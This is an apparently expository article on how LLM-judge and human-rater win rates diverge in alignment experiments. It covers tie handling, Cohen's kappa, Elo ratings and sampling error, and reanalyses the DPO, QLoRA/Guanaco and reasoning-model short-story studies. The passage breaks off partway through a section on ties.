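# When model-judged and human-judged win rates disagree in alignment experiments

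## What does a win rate measure, and when do two win rates disagree?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to give answers that suit the people who ask. Researchers call this step alignment, and by that they mostly mean making a model follow instructions and give helpful answers, as well as avoid harm. To test a new training method, they have the newly trained model and another model answer the same questions. The new model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer its answer.

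Early experiments used human evaluators, called raters. Most papers now use another language model, called the judge. Raters and judges often reach the same result, but sometimes the judge gives the winner a clear lead where the raters give it a narrow one, and sometimes they pick different winners. Understanding these disagreements requires knowing how a win rate is calculated.

### From prompts to a percentage

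In an experiment, two models answer the same fixed list of prompts. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has 805 prompts, many of them open-ended, and Arena-Hard has 500, which lean towards technical problems. The evaluator reads each prompt with the two answers side by side, without the models' names, and picks the better answer or calls a tie. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) follows the usual arrangement for these two tests, in which every model is compared with the same older version of GPT-4 and its score is its win rate against that version.

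Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so careful experimenters run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. When Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, instructing it to choose without giving any reasoning, its two verdicts conflicted on 58.3% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 50.7% of the Arena-Hard ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a conservative rule under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie.

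A win rate also depends on how ties are counted. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side, while other experimenters drop ties. With 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses, the first rule gives a win rate of 60% and the second gives 62.5%. Human and model-judged win rates can therefore differ only because they treat ties differently, so anyone comparing them should check that both use the same rule.

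Model judges took over from human raters because they are cheaper and faster. Zheng and colleagues, who paid their raters $20 for every 20 questions, called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared the costs of making 19,500 judgments. A cheap commercial model finishes in under an hour for less than $7, while people would need about 100 days and $81,981. The human figures are estimates from text length and published rates for labelling costs and reading speed, and the 100 days assume one person reading around the clock, but the difference is so large that the exact figures hardly matter. Han and Kim spent about $157 on more than 50,000 verdicts from five model judges.

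### Verdicts, margins and winners

A model judge and a group of human raters can disagree on single comparisons, on the size of the win rate, or on which model won. Even if they agree on most comparisons, they can pick different winners. They can also produce the same win rate while preferring different answers.

Leave ties aside for the moment, and suppose that each comparison has one human verdict and one verdict from the judge. In a share *a* of the comparisons both favour model A, and in a share *d* both favour model B. In a share *b* only the raters favour A, and in a share *c* only the judge does. The human win rate of model A is then *a* + *b* and the judge's is *a* + *c*, so that

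human win rate − judge win rate = *b* − *c*

disagreement rate = *b* + *c*

The agreement rate is whatever remains, 1 − (*b* + *c*). Here are three invented experiments with 100 comparisons each:

| Experiment | Both favour A (*a*) | Only raters favour A (*b*) | Only judge favours A (*c*) | Both favour B (*d*) | Human win rate | Judge win rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 35 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 55% | 55% | 60% |
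| Uneven split | 35 | 28 | 12 | 25 | 63% | 47% | 60% |
| Few but one-sided | 46 | 6 | 0 | 48 | 52% | 46% | 94% |

In the even split, the raters and the judge both produce a 55% win rate although they differ on 40 of 100 comparisons, because the disagreements cancel. In the uneven split they also differ on 40, but the raters prefer A overall and the judge prefers B, which is a reversal. A reversal can happen even at 94% agreement if the contest is close and all six disagreements go in the same direction.

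The winner therefore depends on which system the disagreements favor. The disagreement rate only sets the maximum gap between the two win rates. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of testing judges one item at a time, which overlooks a judge's bias for or against particular systems. Such bias can change a ranking. When ties count as half a win, a comparison that the raters call a tie and the judge calls a win moves the gap half as much as one where they pick opposite winners.

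### Agreement beyond chance

Two evaluators who tossed coins would agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 60% is worth less than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate, and *p*ₑ is the agreement rate expected if both evaluators kept their overall win rates but decided each case independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the even split above, both evaluators favour A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505. Since *p*ₒ is 0.60, kappa is (0.60 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.19.

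Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one model is far ahead. If both evaluators favour A in 90% of cases, they will agree on 82% by chance alone. Liu and colleagues preferred kappa to plain accuracy for this reason. But kappa does not show whether the evaluators pick different winners. In the uneven split, where they do, kappa is 0.21, slightly higher than in the experiment where the win rates match.

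Published kappas tend to be much lower than published agreement rates. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, on human-rated comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench test. Agreement rates were 79% to 85%, while kappas were 0.38 to 0.51, a difference the paper attributes to chance agreement. Chance agreement can hardly be the whole explanation, because 85% agreement on an evenly balanced two-way choice gives a kappa of 0.70. The paper's agreement rates leave out comparisons that raters called a tie, but its kappas seem to include them, so ties probably account for part of the difference.

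### From win rates to rankings

With more than two models, researchers usually turn the pairwise results into one rating per model. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, set out the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a strength θ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on another scale:

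probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where *D* is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. In the other direction, a win rate of 55% amounts to a lead of only 35 points.

Han and Kim measured agreement on verdicts, winners and rankings in the same data. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and had five judges decide them again. All five agreed poorly with the voters on single verdicts, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. These values slightly understate agreement, since the sample contained no human ties, while the judges called a tie in 12% to 22% of cases. Some judges did much better at naming the winner in the 23 pairs of models where the votes showed a clear one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,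 with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, named the voters' winner in 22 of the 23. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, reached a clear result for 14 pairs and agreed with the voters on seven of them, about what chance would produce.

The judges' rankings of the nine models varied just as widely. Han and Kim compared each judge's ranking with the voters' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and found values from 0.17 to 0.89. Of the 36 possible pairs of models, a judge with a tau of 0.89 orders two differently from the voters, and a judge with a tau of 0.17 orders fifteen differently. Luna, the lowest-scoring judge, ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may reflect that setting rather than the model. The two best judges agreed only weakly with the voters on single verdicts but produced nearly the same winners and nearly the same ranking.

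### The claim that judges agree with people as well as people do

This claim goes back to Zheng and colleagues. In 2023 they wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with a follow-up each, on subjects from role-play to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. The strongest was GPT-4 and the weakest LLaMA-13B, a base model without any chat training. Fifty-eight raters, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the pairs as well, in both orders. (Whenever a rater voted against GPT-4, the rater also got to see its reasoning, and some were willing to change their vote.)

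Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a rater 85% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. On the follow-up questions, the figures were 85% and 82%. On a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time, again excluding ties.

Leaving out the ties removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and raters on the opening questions, including every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. With the ties included, agreement between GPT-4 and raters fell to 66%, compared with 63% between two raters. On the follow-up questions, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and raters and 67% between two raters.

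The lead of 85% over 81% is also less impressive than it looks, because it rests on 859 and 479 votes and is just under two standard errors. The method of counting can also favour the judge, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, whereas a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. If every question divided the raters 90 to 10, two raters would agree 82% of the time, and a judge that always chose the majority's answer would agree with a rater 90% of the time. A consistent judge can therefore agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, even if it is no better at assessing quality.

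Later tests of the claim have had mixed results. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with people on 1,994 items, each annotated by three people. The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80, and 27 of the judges counted as human-level or better. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) notes that evaluations often compare a judge with the pooled verdict of several raters but compare the raters only with one another individually, which is not like for like. A matched baseline holds one rater out and compares both that person and the judge with the remaining raters. With this baseline, GPT-4-turbo scored significantly below people on every criterion for summaries of computer code, both over all items and on those where the raters agreed most. Whether a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with one another evidently depends on the task and on which people are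 used for the comparison.

### Why close contests are the risky ones

Zheng and colleagues also calculated the agreement rate separately for each pair of models. When two models had similar win rates, GPT-4 and the raters agreed on about 70% of the votes that were not ties. Agreement rose as the gap in win rates widened, reaching nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The average of 85% therefore depends on how many easy pairs, such as GPT-4 against an untrained base model, the experimenters included.

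The judge is most likely to change the winner in close contests, where it disagrees with the raters most often and the lead is smallest. If the raters give model A a 90% win rate and the judge disagrees with them on 2% of comparisons, the judge's win rate for A must lie between 88% and 92%, so A still wins. But if the raters give A 53% and the judge disagrees on 30% of comparisons, the winner can change. For example, if the judge switches 17% of comparisons from A to B and 13% from B to A, A's win rate falls to 49% and B wins.

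Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, because the answers in a close comparison are often about equally good and human judges are inconsistent too. Feng and colleagues tested whether verdicts on a pair of answers stayed the same when the order was swapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of their thirteen judges, was inconsistent on 7% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 25% when a single model had written them all. For human judges, with a different person reading each order, the rate rose from 14.5% to 33.2%.

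Brocai and Becker are less worried by the same pattern. They argue that when the aim is to rank a wide field of models, errors on close pairs matter little, and errors on pairs far apart in ability do the damage. They simulated judges that all agreed with the human verdict exactly 60% of the time, and the rankings were much worse when the errors fell on the distant pairs. This is sound advice for choosing a judge to rank a wide field, but it is less reassuring for an alignment experiment, where the only comparison is often between a model and a slightly retrained version of itself. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more as tests come to compare leading models of similar strength. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that the performance of automatic rankings dropped sharply when the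 models were close in ability.

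## In which experiments did people and the judge pick different winners?

Three published experiments report enough about their human raters and their model judge for readers to check whether the two picked different winners only by chance. One from 2023 compares training methods on a summarising task, and another from the same year is a tournament between chatbots. The third, from 2026, compares reasoning models with ordinary ones as writers of short stories.

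### Summaries of Reddit posts

In early 2023, developers usually trained a language model on human preferences in two stages. They first trained a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then used reinforcement learning, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

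Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO by training models to summarise Reddit posts. Both models started from the same version of GPT-J, an open model that had already learned from human-written summaries. GPT-4 judged the main results, and the researchers ran a small human study to check whether they could rely on its judgments. The study compared summaries from three models with those from the PPO model at temperature 0. (Temperature sets how much randomness enters the choice of each word, and PPO worked best with none.) The three were the DPO model, the starting model without any preference training, and the PPO model at temperature 1, where the added randomness makes its summaries much worse.

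The raters were 25 volunteers from Stanford, mostly in computer science, and each compared 25 pairs of summaries. For the DPO contest, the researchers drew 150 pairs and assigned two raters to each. One volunteer's answers are missing from this contest, and the researchers dropped the few ties, which left 272 judgments.

Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the summaries with two prompts. In the simple prompt, they asked which summary better covered the post's most important points. In the concise prompt, they also asked that the summary leave out unimportant details, and added that a good summary is "both precise and concise". They tried the second prompt because GPT-4, given the first, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

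| Contestant against PPO at temperature 0 | Raters' win rate | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | Agreement with raters, simple | Agreement with raters, concise | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% | 70% | 67% | 65% |
| Starting model | 43% | 27% | 32% | 77% | 79% | not measured |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% | 86% | 85% | 87% |

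The raters preferred DPO to PPO. GPT-4 narrowly preferred PPO with the simple prompt, even though that prompt contained the same question, word for word, as the raters' survey form. With the concise prompt, which contained a slightly different question, GPT-4 also preferred DPO.

Neither the human preference nor GPT-4's is very certain. If all 272 human judgments were independent, the 95% interval around 58% would be 52% to 64%. But most pairs have judgments from two people, who agree more often than chance, so the interval is about 51% to 65%, which barely excludes an even split. GPT-4's 47% on 150 pairs has an interval of about 39% to 55%, so its preference for PPO could easily be chance.

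The gap between the two win rates is more certain than either winner, because the raters and GPT-4 judged the same summaries. They disagreed on 30% of judgments, and the raters' win rate for DPO was 11 points higher. By the arithmetic of the previous section, only the raters chose DPO in about 20.5% of judgments (roughly 56), and only GPT-4 did in about 9.5% (roughly 26). If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 experiments, or about once in 50 if each pair of summaries is counted once instead of twice. GPT-4 was almost certainly more favourable to PPO than the raters were, though either might pick a different winner with fresh summaries.

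The concise prompt brought GPT-4's win rates closer to the raters', even though their agreement on individual verdicts fell slightly, from 70% to 67%. The win rates moved closer because the disagreements were more balanced. In about 18.5% of judgments only the raters favoured DPO, and in 14.5% only GPT-4 did. Anyone choosing the prompt by agreement rate would have picked the one that produced the reversal. With that prompt, GPT-4 also passed a common test for judges, since it agreed with raters more often than two raters agreed with each other on these pairs (65%).

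People and GPT-4 picked the same winner in the other two contests, but one of them had the largest gap in the study. The starting model's win rate against PPO was 43% with the raters and 27% with GPT-4 using the simple prompt. The raters already had PPO ahead, so GPT-4's preference for PPO only widened its lead. With the concise prompt the gap was still 11 points, as large as the one that changed the winner in the DPO contest. All six of GPT-4's win rates are below the raters', so GPT-4 favoured PPO at temperature 0 more than people did, against every opponent and with both prompts.

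Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable stand-in for people and used the concise prompt for their main results. They openly explain that they chose this prompt because its win rates looked more like the raters'. The choice was sensible, but it means that the match between 54% and 58% is not independent evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people. The main results may also depend on the prompt. In those results, DPO won about 61% of its comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO about 57%, a difference of four points, while a change of wording in the human study moved GPT-4's win rate for DPO by seven points.

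### A small chatbot in third or last place

The second reversal involves models that had no preference training of this kind. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) developed a way to fine-tune large models on a single graphics card by storing their parameters at low precision. They used it to train four chatbots, called Guanaco, to imitate the best answers in a crowd-sourced set of conversations. The chatbots had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. They were then entered in a tournament with four other systems, using 80 prompts.

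Three crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each comparison, and GPT-4 judged it with the answers in both orders. The workers and GPT-4 could all call a tie. Each system started with an Elo rating of 1,000, which changed more after a match when the result was more surprising. Because the final ratings depend on the order of the matches, Dettmers and colleagues averaged them over 10,000 random orders.

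| System | Rating from raters | Rank | Rating from GPT-4 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1 | 1348 | 1 |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 | 2 | 1022 | 2 |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 | 3 | 879 | 8 |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 | 4 | 992 | 3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 | 5 | 974 | 4 |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 | 6 | 913 | 6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 916 | 7 | 966 | 5 |
| Bard | 909 | 8 | 902 | 7 |

The smallest Guanaco came third with the human raters and last with GPT-4. Its ratings correspond to a win rate against ChatGPT of 63% with the raters and 38% with GPT-4.

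Apart from Guanaco-7B, the two rankings are nearly the same. Dettmers and colleagues report two measures of how well the rankings match, a Kendall's tau of 0.43 and a Spearman correlation of 0.55. The ranks they print give somewhat higher values, 0.57 and 0.62. On those ranks, the raters and GPT-4 order six of the 28 pairs of systems differently. Five of the six include Guanaco-7B, and the other is Guanaco-13B against ChatGPT. Without Guanaco-7B, tau would be 0.90. A rank correlation doesn't show this pattern, because many small swaps and one model far out of place can produce the same value.

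Agreement on individual comparisons was low. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that also works for more than two evaluators, was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the raters' majority vote and 0.42 among the raters themselves. The raters agreed less when comparing two strong systems. When the researchers compared some answers from ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B themselves, they often disagreed about which was better.

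GPT-4 also rated its own answers much higher than the human raters did, at 1348 against 1176, which may be a sign of self-preference. Because Elo points gained by one system are lost by others, the seven other systems were rated about 25 points lower on average under GPT-4's judging. Guanaco-7B lost 131 points, while ChatGPT gained 50.

It is harder to tell whether the disagreement over Guanaco-7B exceeds chance than it was in the DPO study. The paper gives each of GPT-4's ratings an interval of only ±1 point, but that interval reflects only the random order of the matches and would be about as narrow with ten prompts as with 80. As a rough check, suppose that the 63% and the 38% came only from the 80 prompts that Guanaco-7B and ChatGPT both answered, and that the raters and the judge disagreed on half of them. The 25-point gap would still be more than three standard errors. Guanaco-7B is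 the most extreme of eight systems, which makes its gap look a little more significant than it is. Even allowing for that, chance is an unlikely explanation.

GPT-4 also judged a second tournament, with 953 prompts from another source. Guanaco-7B again came last, this time of seven systems, with an implied win rate of 29% against ChatGPT. GPT-4's low ranking of the model therefore holds on a larger set of questions, but nobody repeated the human tournament.

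The four Guanaco models were trained on the same conversations and differ mainly in size. GPT-4 ranked them from largest to smallest, but the crowd workers put the 7B model level with the 33B model and above the 13B one. Scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge make the judge's order more plausible, since the 7B model scored 36.6% and the 33B model 57.0%. However, Dettmers and colleagues themselves found that such scores are a poor guide to chatbot quality, and the crowd workers may have liked something about the 7B model's answers that has little to do with knowledge.

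Human raters placed all four of the paper's own Guanaco models above ChatGPT, while GPT-4 placed only the two largest there. The paper's best-known claim, that Guanaco reaches 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance, comes from GPT-4, which scored both chatbots' answers out of ten. Based on the human ratings, the same model would beat ChatGPT in about 65% of comparisons.

### Short stories by reasoning models

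Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They do much better than older models on mathematics and programming. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests whether they also write better fiction. Its experiment has the widest gap of the three between human-judged and model-judged win rates.

The researchers collected 20 story premises from two writing websites, including one in which the tree from the front yard knocks on the door during a storm and asks to come in. For each premise, a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same company each wrote a story of about 500 words. There were three contests of 20 pairs each. The first two compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 adjusted its reasoning length automatically in the first and ran at a high reasoning setting in the second. The third compared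 DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. This is the closest comparison available because R1 and V3 were built from the same base model and differ mainly in R1's training to reason, though other parts of their training also differ.

Seven undergraduates in English and psychology, chosen from 70 applicants, read all 60 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written each one. For every pair, they picked the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and then the better one overall, with no ties allowed. The judge was an ensemble of five set-ups built from two Llama models and one Qwen model. It scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on the same five qualities, using whichever set-up had done best on that quality in earlier tests. The story with the higher average won.

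The judge and the raters picked different winners in the DeepSeek contest, where R1 won 95% of the pairs with the judge but 42.9% of the raters' votes. Both picked GPT-5 in the two GPT contests, but the judge chose it every time, while the raters gave it 60.0% and 62.9% of their votes. Across all three contests, the judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%), while the raters gave reasoning models 55.2% of their votes.

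Part of the gap between the judge's 98.3% and the raters' 55.2% could come from how they were counted, because the judge's figure is a share of pairs and the raters' is a share of individual votes. If four of seven readers had preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, it would have won 57% of the votes but 100% of the pairs by majority.

In the DeepSeek contest, however, counting by pairs makes the gap larger. The judge agreed with the raters' majority on only six of the 20 pairs (30%). The judge chose R1 in 19 pairs (95%), so the majority must have chosen it in either five (25%) or seven (35%). In the 14 pairs where they disagreed, the judge chose R1 at least 13 times, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

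The readers' preference for V3 is much less certain. The 95% interval around their 42.9% runs from 27.4% to 57.5%, so it includes an even split, as do the intervals for the two GPT contests. The intervals are wide because there were only seven readers and their tastes differed greatly. One gave reasoning models 80% of overall votes, and another gave them 36.7%. On the overall question, two readers picked the same story 51.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the judge favoured R1 far more than the readers did, but only weak evidence that readers prefer V3.

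Differences in taste cannot explain every case. In one pair, all seven readers preferred V3's story, and one complained that R1's "takes too long to reach the prompt". The judge still gave R1 the higher average score and the higher engagement score, although no reader had voted for R1 on engagement.

Before using the judge, the researchers tested it on 97 stories from an earlier study, where its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the average human rating. They selected the set-ups on the same stories, so the true figure is probably lower, as they point out. The earlier collection also mixed stories by people with stories by 2023 models, many of them weak, so quality varied widely. Five readers' average ratings were moderately reliable on those stories, with a coefficient of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the new pairs, the coefficient for five readers would be about 0.27. Even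 a judge that can tell good stories from bad ones may find little difference between two competent stories.

Converting scores into wins also made the ensemble's preference look stronger than it was. R1's stories scored an average of only 0.21 points higher than V3's on the five-point scale, but a lead that small produces a 95% win rate if it appears in nearly every comparison. Scores and wins from the same judge can even give different winners. In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare their small chatbot, MiniChat, with a larger one, Phoenix, on the same 80 prompts as the Guanaco tournament. MiniChat had the higher average score, 7.35 against 6.95, but Phoenix won more of the individual comparisons.

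It is not clear why the ensemble favoured reasoning models. The judges came from different model families than the writers, so they were not rewarding their own answers. Most of them were also older than the reasoning models, and there was no sign that they preferred familiar text. In all 60 pairs, the reasoning model's story was measured as less predictable to one of the Llama judges. Length is also an unlikely reason. R1's stories were about 95 words longer than V3's, but the ensemble tended to score longer stories lower on most qualities. It gave higher scores to stories with short sentences, which may explain some of GPT-5's advantage, since its sentences averaged 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. R1's and V3's sentences, however, were almost the same length.

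### How firm are the reversals?

| Experiment | Human result | Judge result | Sample | Does the gap exceed noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against PPO, simple prompt | DPO wins 58% | DPO wins 47% | About 150 pairs of summaries, 272 human judgments | Very probably, but each side's own lead is small or uncertain |
| DPO against PPO, concise prompt | DPO wins 58% | DPO wins 54% | The same | No, and both name the same winner |
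| Guanaco-7B against ChatGPT | Guanaco wins 63%, from ratings | Guanaco wins 38%, from ratings | 80 prompts, three raters per comparison | Probably, though the paper gives no suitable interval |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | R1 gets 42.9% of votes | R1 wins 95% of pairs | 20 pairs of stories, seven raters | Yes, but the raters' lead for V3 could be chance |

A reversal means that the judge's win rate differs from the raters' and that the two lie on opposite sides of 50%. All three experiments give good evidence of a difference, but the evidence that the rates lie on opposite sides of 50% is weaker, mostly because the human samples are small. With a few hundred votes, a true human win rate of 55% is hard to distinguish from an even split, and human votes are expensive to collect. The DeepSeek contest is the clearest example. If a much larger group of readers were evenly divided between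 R1 and V3, the study would no longer contain a reversal, but the judge's 95% would still be far from the human win rate.

Who the human raters are matters, as well as how many there are. Computer science students, anonymous crowd workers and literature students may well want different things from an answer, and none of these groups represents the public. In each experiment, "the human result" means the result from one such group.

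The three gaps do not have much in common otherwise. In the DPO study a change of prompt removed the reversal. In the tournament, one model out of eight was responsible for nearly all the disorder. The story judges leaned the same way in almost every pair, and all five set-ups did so when the researchers examined them separately. (Three of the five ran on the same Llama model, so this is weaker confirmation than it sounds.)

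### How common are reversals?

Estimating how often people and the judge pick different winners requires counting all the comparisons, including those where they agreed. In the DPO study, they picked different winners in one of three contests with the simple prompt and in none with the concise prompt. They also differed on six of 28 pairs of systems in the Guanaco tournament and in one of three contests in the story study. These proportions are probably too high for alignment experiments in general, because this section includes only studies with at least one such disagreement.

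Han and Kim come closer to a proper count of reversals with their Chatbot Arena data, because they chose the pairs of models without regard to whether the judges agreed with the voters. The rate depended heavily on the judge, ranging from at most one pair in 23 for the two best judges to half of the decided pairs for the worst. It also depends on which pairs are counted. Han and Kim included only pairs with a clear winner among the voters, which left out the closest ones, where the judge is most likely to pick a different winner.

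Published papers could overstate or understate how often judges and human raters disagree. Researchers tend to mention agreement only briefly, often in an appendix, while a disagreement may become the main finding, as in the story study. But researchers can also respond to a disagreement by improving the judge's prompt until it goes away, and then count only the improved version towards the results. We know about the reversal that Rafailov and colleagues found only because they published both versions. Many experiments have no human votes, so a reversal in them would go unnoticed.

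Experiments in which people and the judge picked the same winner are easy to find, but their human samples are often no better. In one comparison from the DPO study, human raters gave PPO at temperature 1 a 17% win rate against PPO at temperature 0, and GPT-4 gave it 13% or 12%, depending on the prompt. The human figure rests on 199 judgments from the same group of Stanford volunteers, and the gap was so large that almost any judge would have picked the right winner.

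The contest was closer in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new way to model human preferences and train language models on them. The paper uses GPT models to judge its results and compares one of them, GPT-4o-mini, with a person on 500 pairs of answers from AlpacaEval. Both picked the same winner, with a win rate of 55.8% from the judge and 54.6% from the person. They agreed on 442 of the 500 pairs, or 88%, with a kappa of 0.77. The 58 disagreements were split almost evenly, 32 one way and 26 the other.

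This agreement is unusually high, above the 81% between two raters in Zheng and colleagues' study. But Huang and colleagues used a single annotator, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed or whether a larger group would have produced the same win rate. They also don't name the two models whose answers the annotator compared.

The check is also too imprecise for the differences that the paper reports. The judge and the annotator disagreed on 58 of 500 pairs, so the difference between their win rates is uncertain by about three percentage points in either direction. In one of the paper's main comparisons, GPT-4o-mini gave the new method a win rate of 41.9%, after a correction for answer length, and gave the two older methods 41.1% and 40.6%. Two other GPT models ranked the three methods in the same order, so the ranking is less likely to be peculiar to one judge. No person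 compared the three methods, and a human ranking could differ from the judges' even if the agreement measured on the 500 pairs is accurate.

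## How much of a gap comes from chance, ties and divided opinion?

A model judge and human raters can apply the same criteria to answers and still produce different win rates. An experiment covers only a sample of the questions users might ask, so part of any gap is chance. The model may also call ties more or less readily than the raters do. On many questions people disagree with each other, so no single verdict can match all of them.

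### Sampling error

Suppose that a model wins a share *p* of *n* independent comparisons, with no ties. The standard error of its win rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the 95% interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side. In a close contest, that means ±9.8 points with 100 comparisons and ±5.7 points with 300. If the true win rate is 55%, an experiment needs about 780 comparisons to have a four-in-five chance of showing that the model is ahead. If it is 52%, the number rises to about 4,900.

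The gap between the two win rates has its own standard error. When the raters and the judge evaluate the same comparisons, only their disagreements matter. With *b* and *c* as before (the shares in which only the raters, or only the judge, favour model A), it is

√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*)

The table below assumes that the two sides disagree on 30% of comparisons and that each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model, so neither side has a bias.

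| Comparisons | 95% margin for one win rate near 50% | Average gap from chance alone | Gap that chance exceeds one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 4.4 points | 10.7 points |
| 150 | ±8.0 | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| 300 | ±5.7 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

With 150 comparisons, the win rates from two unbiased evaluators would typically differ by three or four points. Chance alone could explain the four-point gap that remained with the concise prompt in the DPO study.

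These figures apply only if the judge and the humans evaluated the same comparisons. Comparing a judge's win rate on a whole test with a human win rate on part of it can be badly misleading. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) has an example, although it measures how well answers cover a topic rather than which ones people prefer. Experts found a gain of 24.9 points on 22 questions, while the judge found 10.0 points on all 179. On those 22 questions, the judge found a gain of 29.9 points, because the random sample happened to include too many questions with a large gain. Corrected for this, the experts' labels implied a gain of 15.5 points on all the questions, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0.

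The correction used a method called prediction-powered inference, in which a judge evaluates everything and human labels on a random subset correct its average error. This can increase the effective size of a small human sample, but only if the judge agrees well with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with the raters is below 0.2. At that level, even unlimited judge verdicts increase the effective sample size by at most 25%. In an evenly balanced contest, an agreement rate of 70% gives a squared correlation of only 0.16, while 85% gives 0.49 and can nearly double the effective sample size. The judge tends to agree least with people when the models being compared are similar, so it helps least in the contests where human samples are most inadequate.

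### Several votes on the same pair

Experimenters often collect several votes on each pair of answers. These votes are not independent, because the raters are all reacting to the same two texts. If model A happened to write an unusually good answer, most of them will vote for it. With *m* votes on each pair and a correlation ρ between any two of them, *N* votes are worth only about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

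independent ones. In the Guanaco tournament, three crowd workers judged each comparison and their kappa was 0.42, which can serve as a rough value for ρ. The 240 votes on 80 prompts were therefore worth about 130 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of workers would have brought the figure only to about 190, because there were still only 80 prompts.

Votes by the same person can also be correlated. The seven readers in the short-story study agreed little on individual pairs, and some liked reasoning models much more than others did overall, so more readers would have helped, as would more stories.

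Adding judges has the same limitation. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a large panel of judges was equivalent to only a few independent votes because the judges' errors were correlated. It also cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large enough budget and under certain assumptions, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones.

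### Ties

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained a small reasoning model with a new kind of reward. As a check, they compared its answers to 150 prompts with those of the same model before this training. Four judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5) and three people without special expertise chose the better answer or called a tie. By majority vote, the judges gave the trained model 95 wins, 35 ties and 20 losses, and the raters gave it 76 wins, 61 ties and 13 losses. The comparison between the two depends on what happens to the ties:

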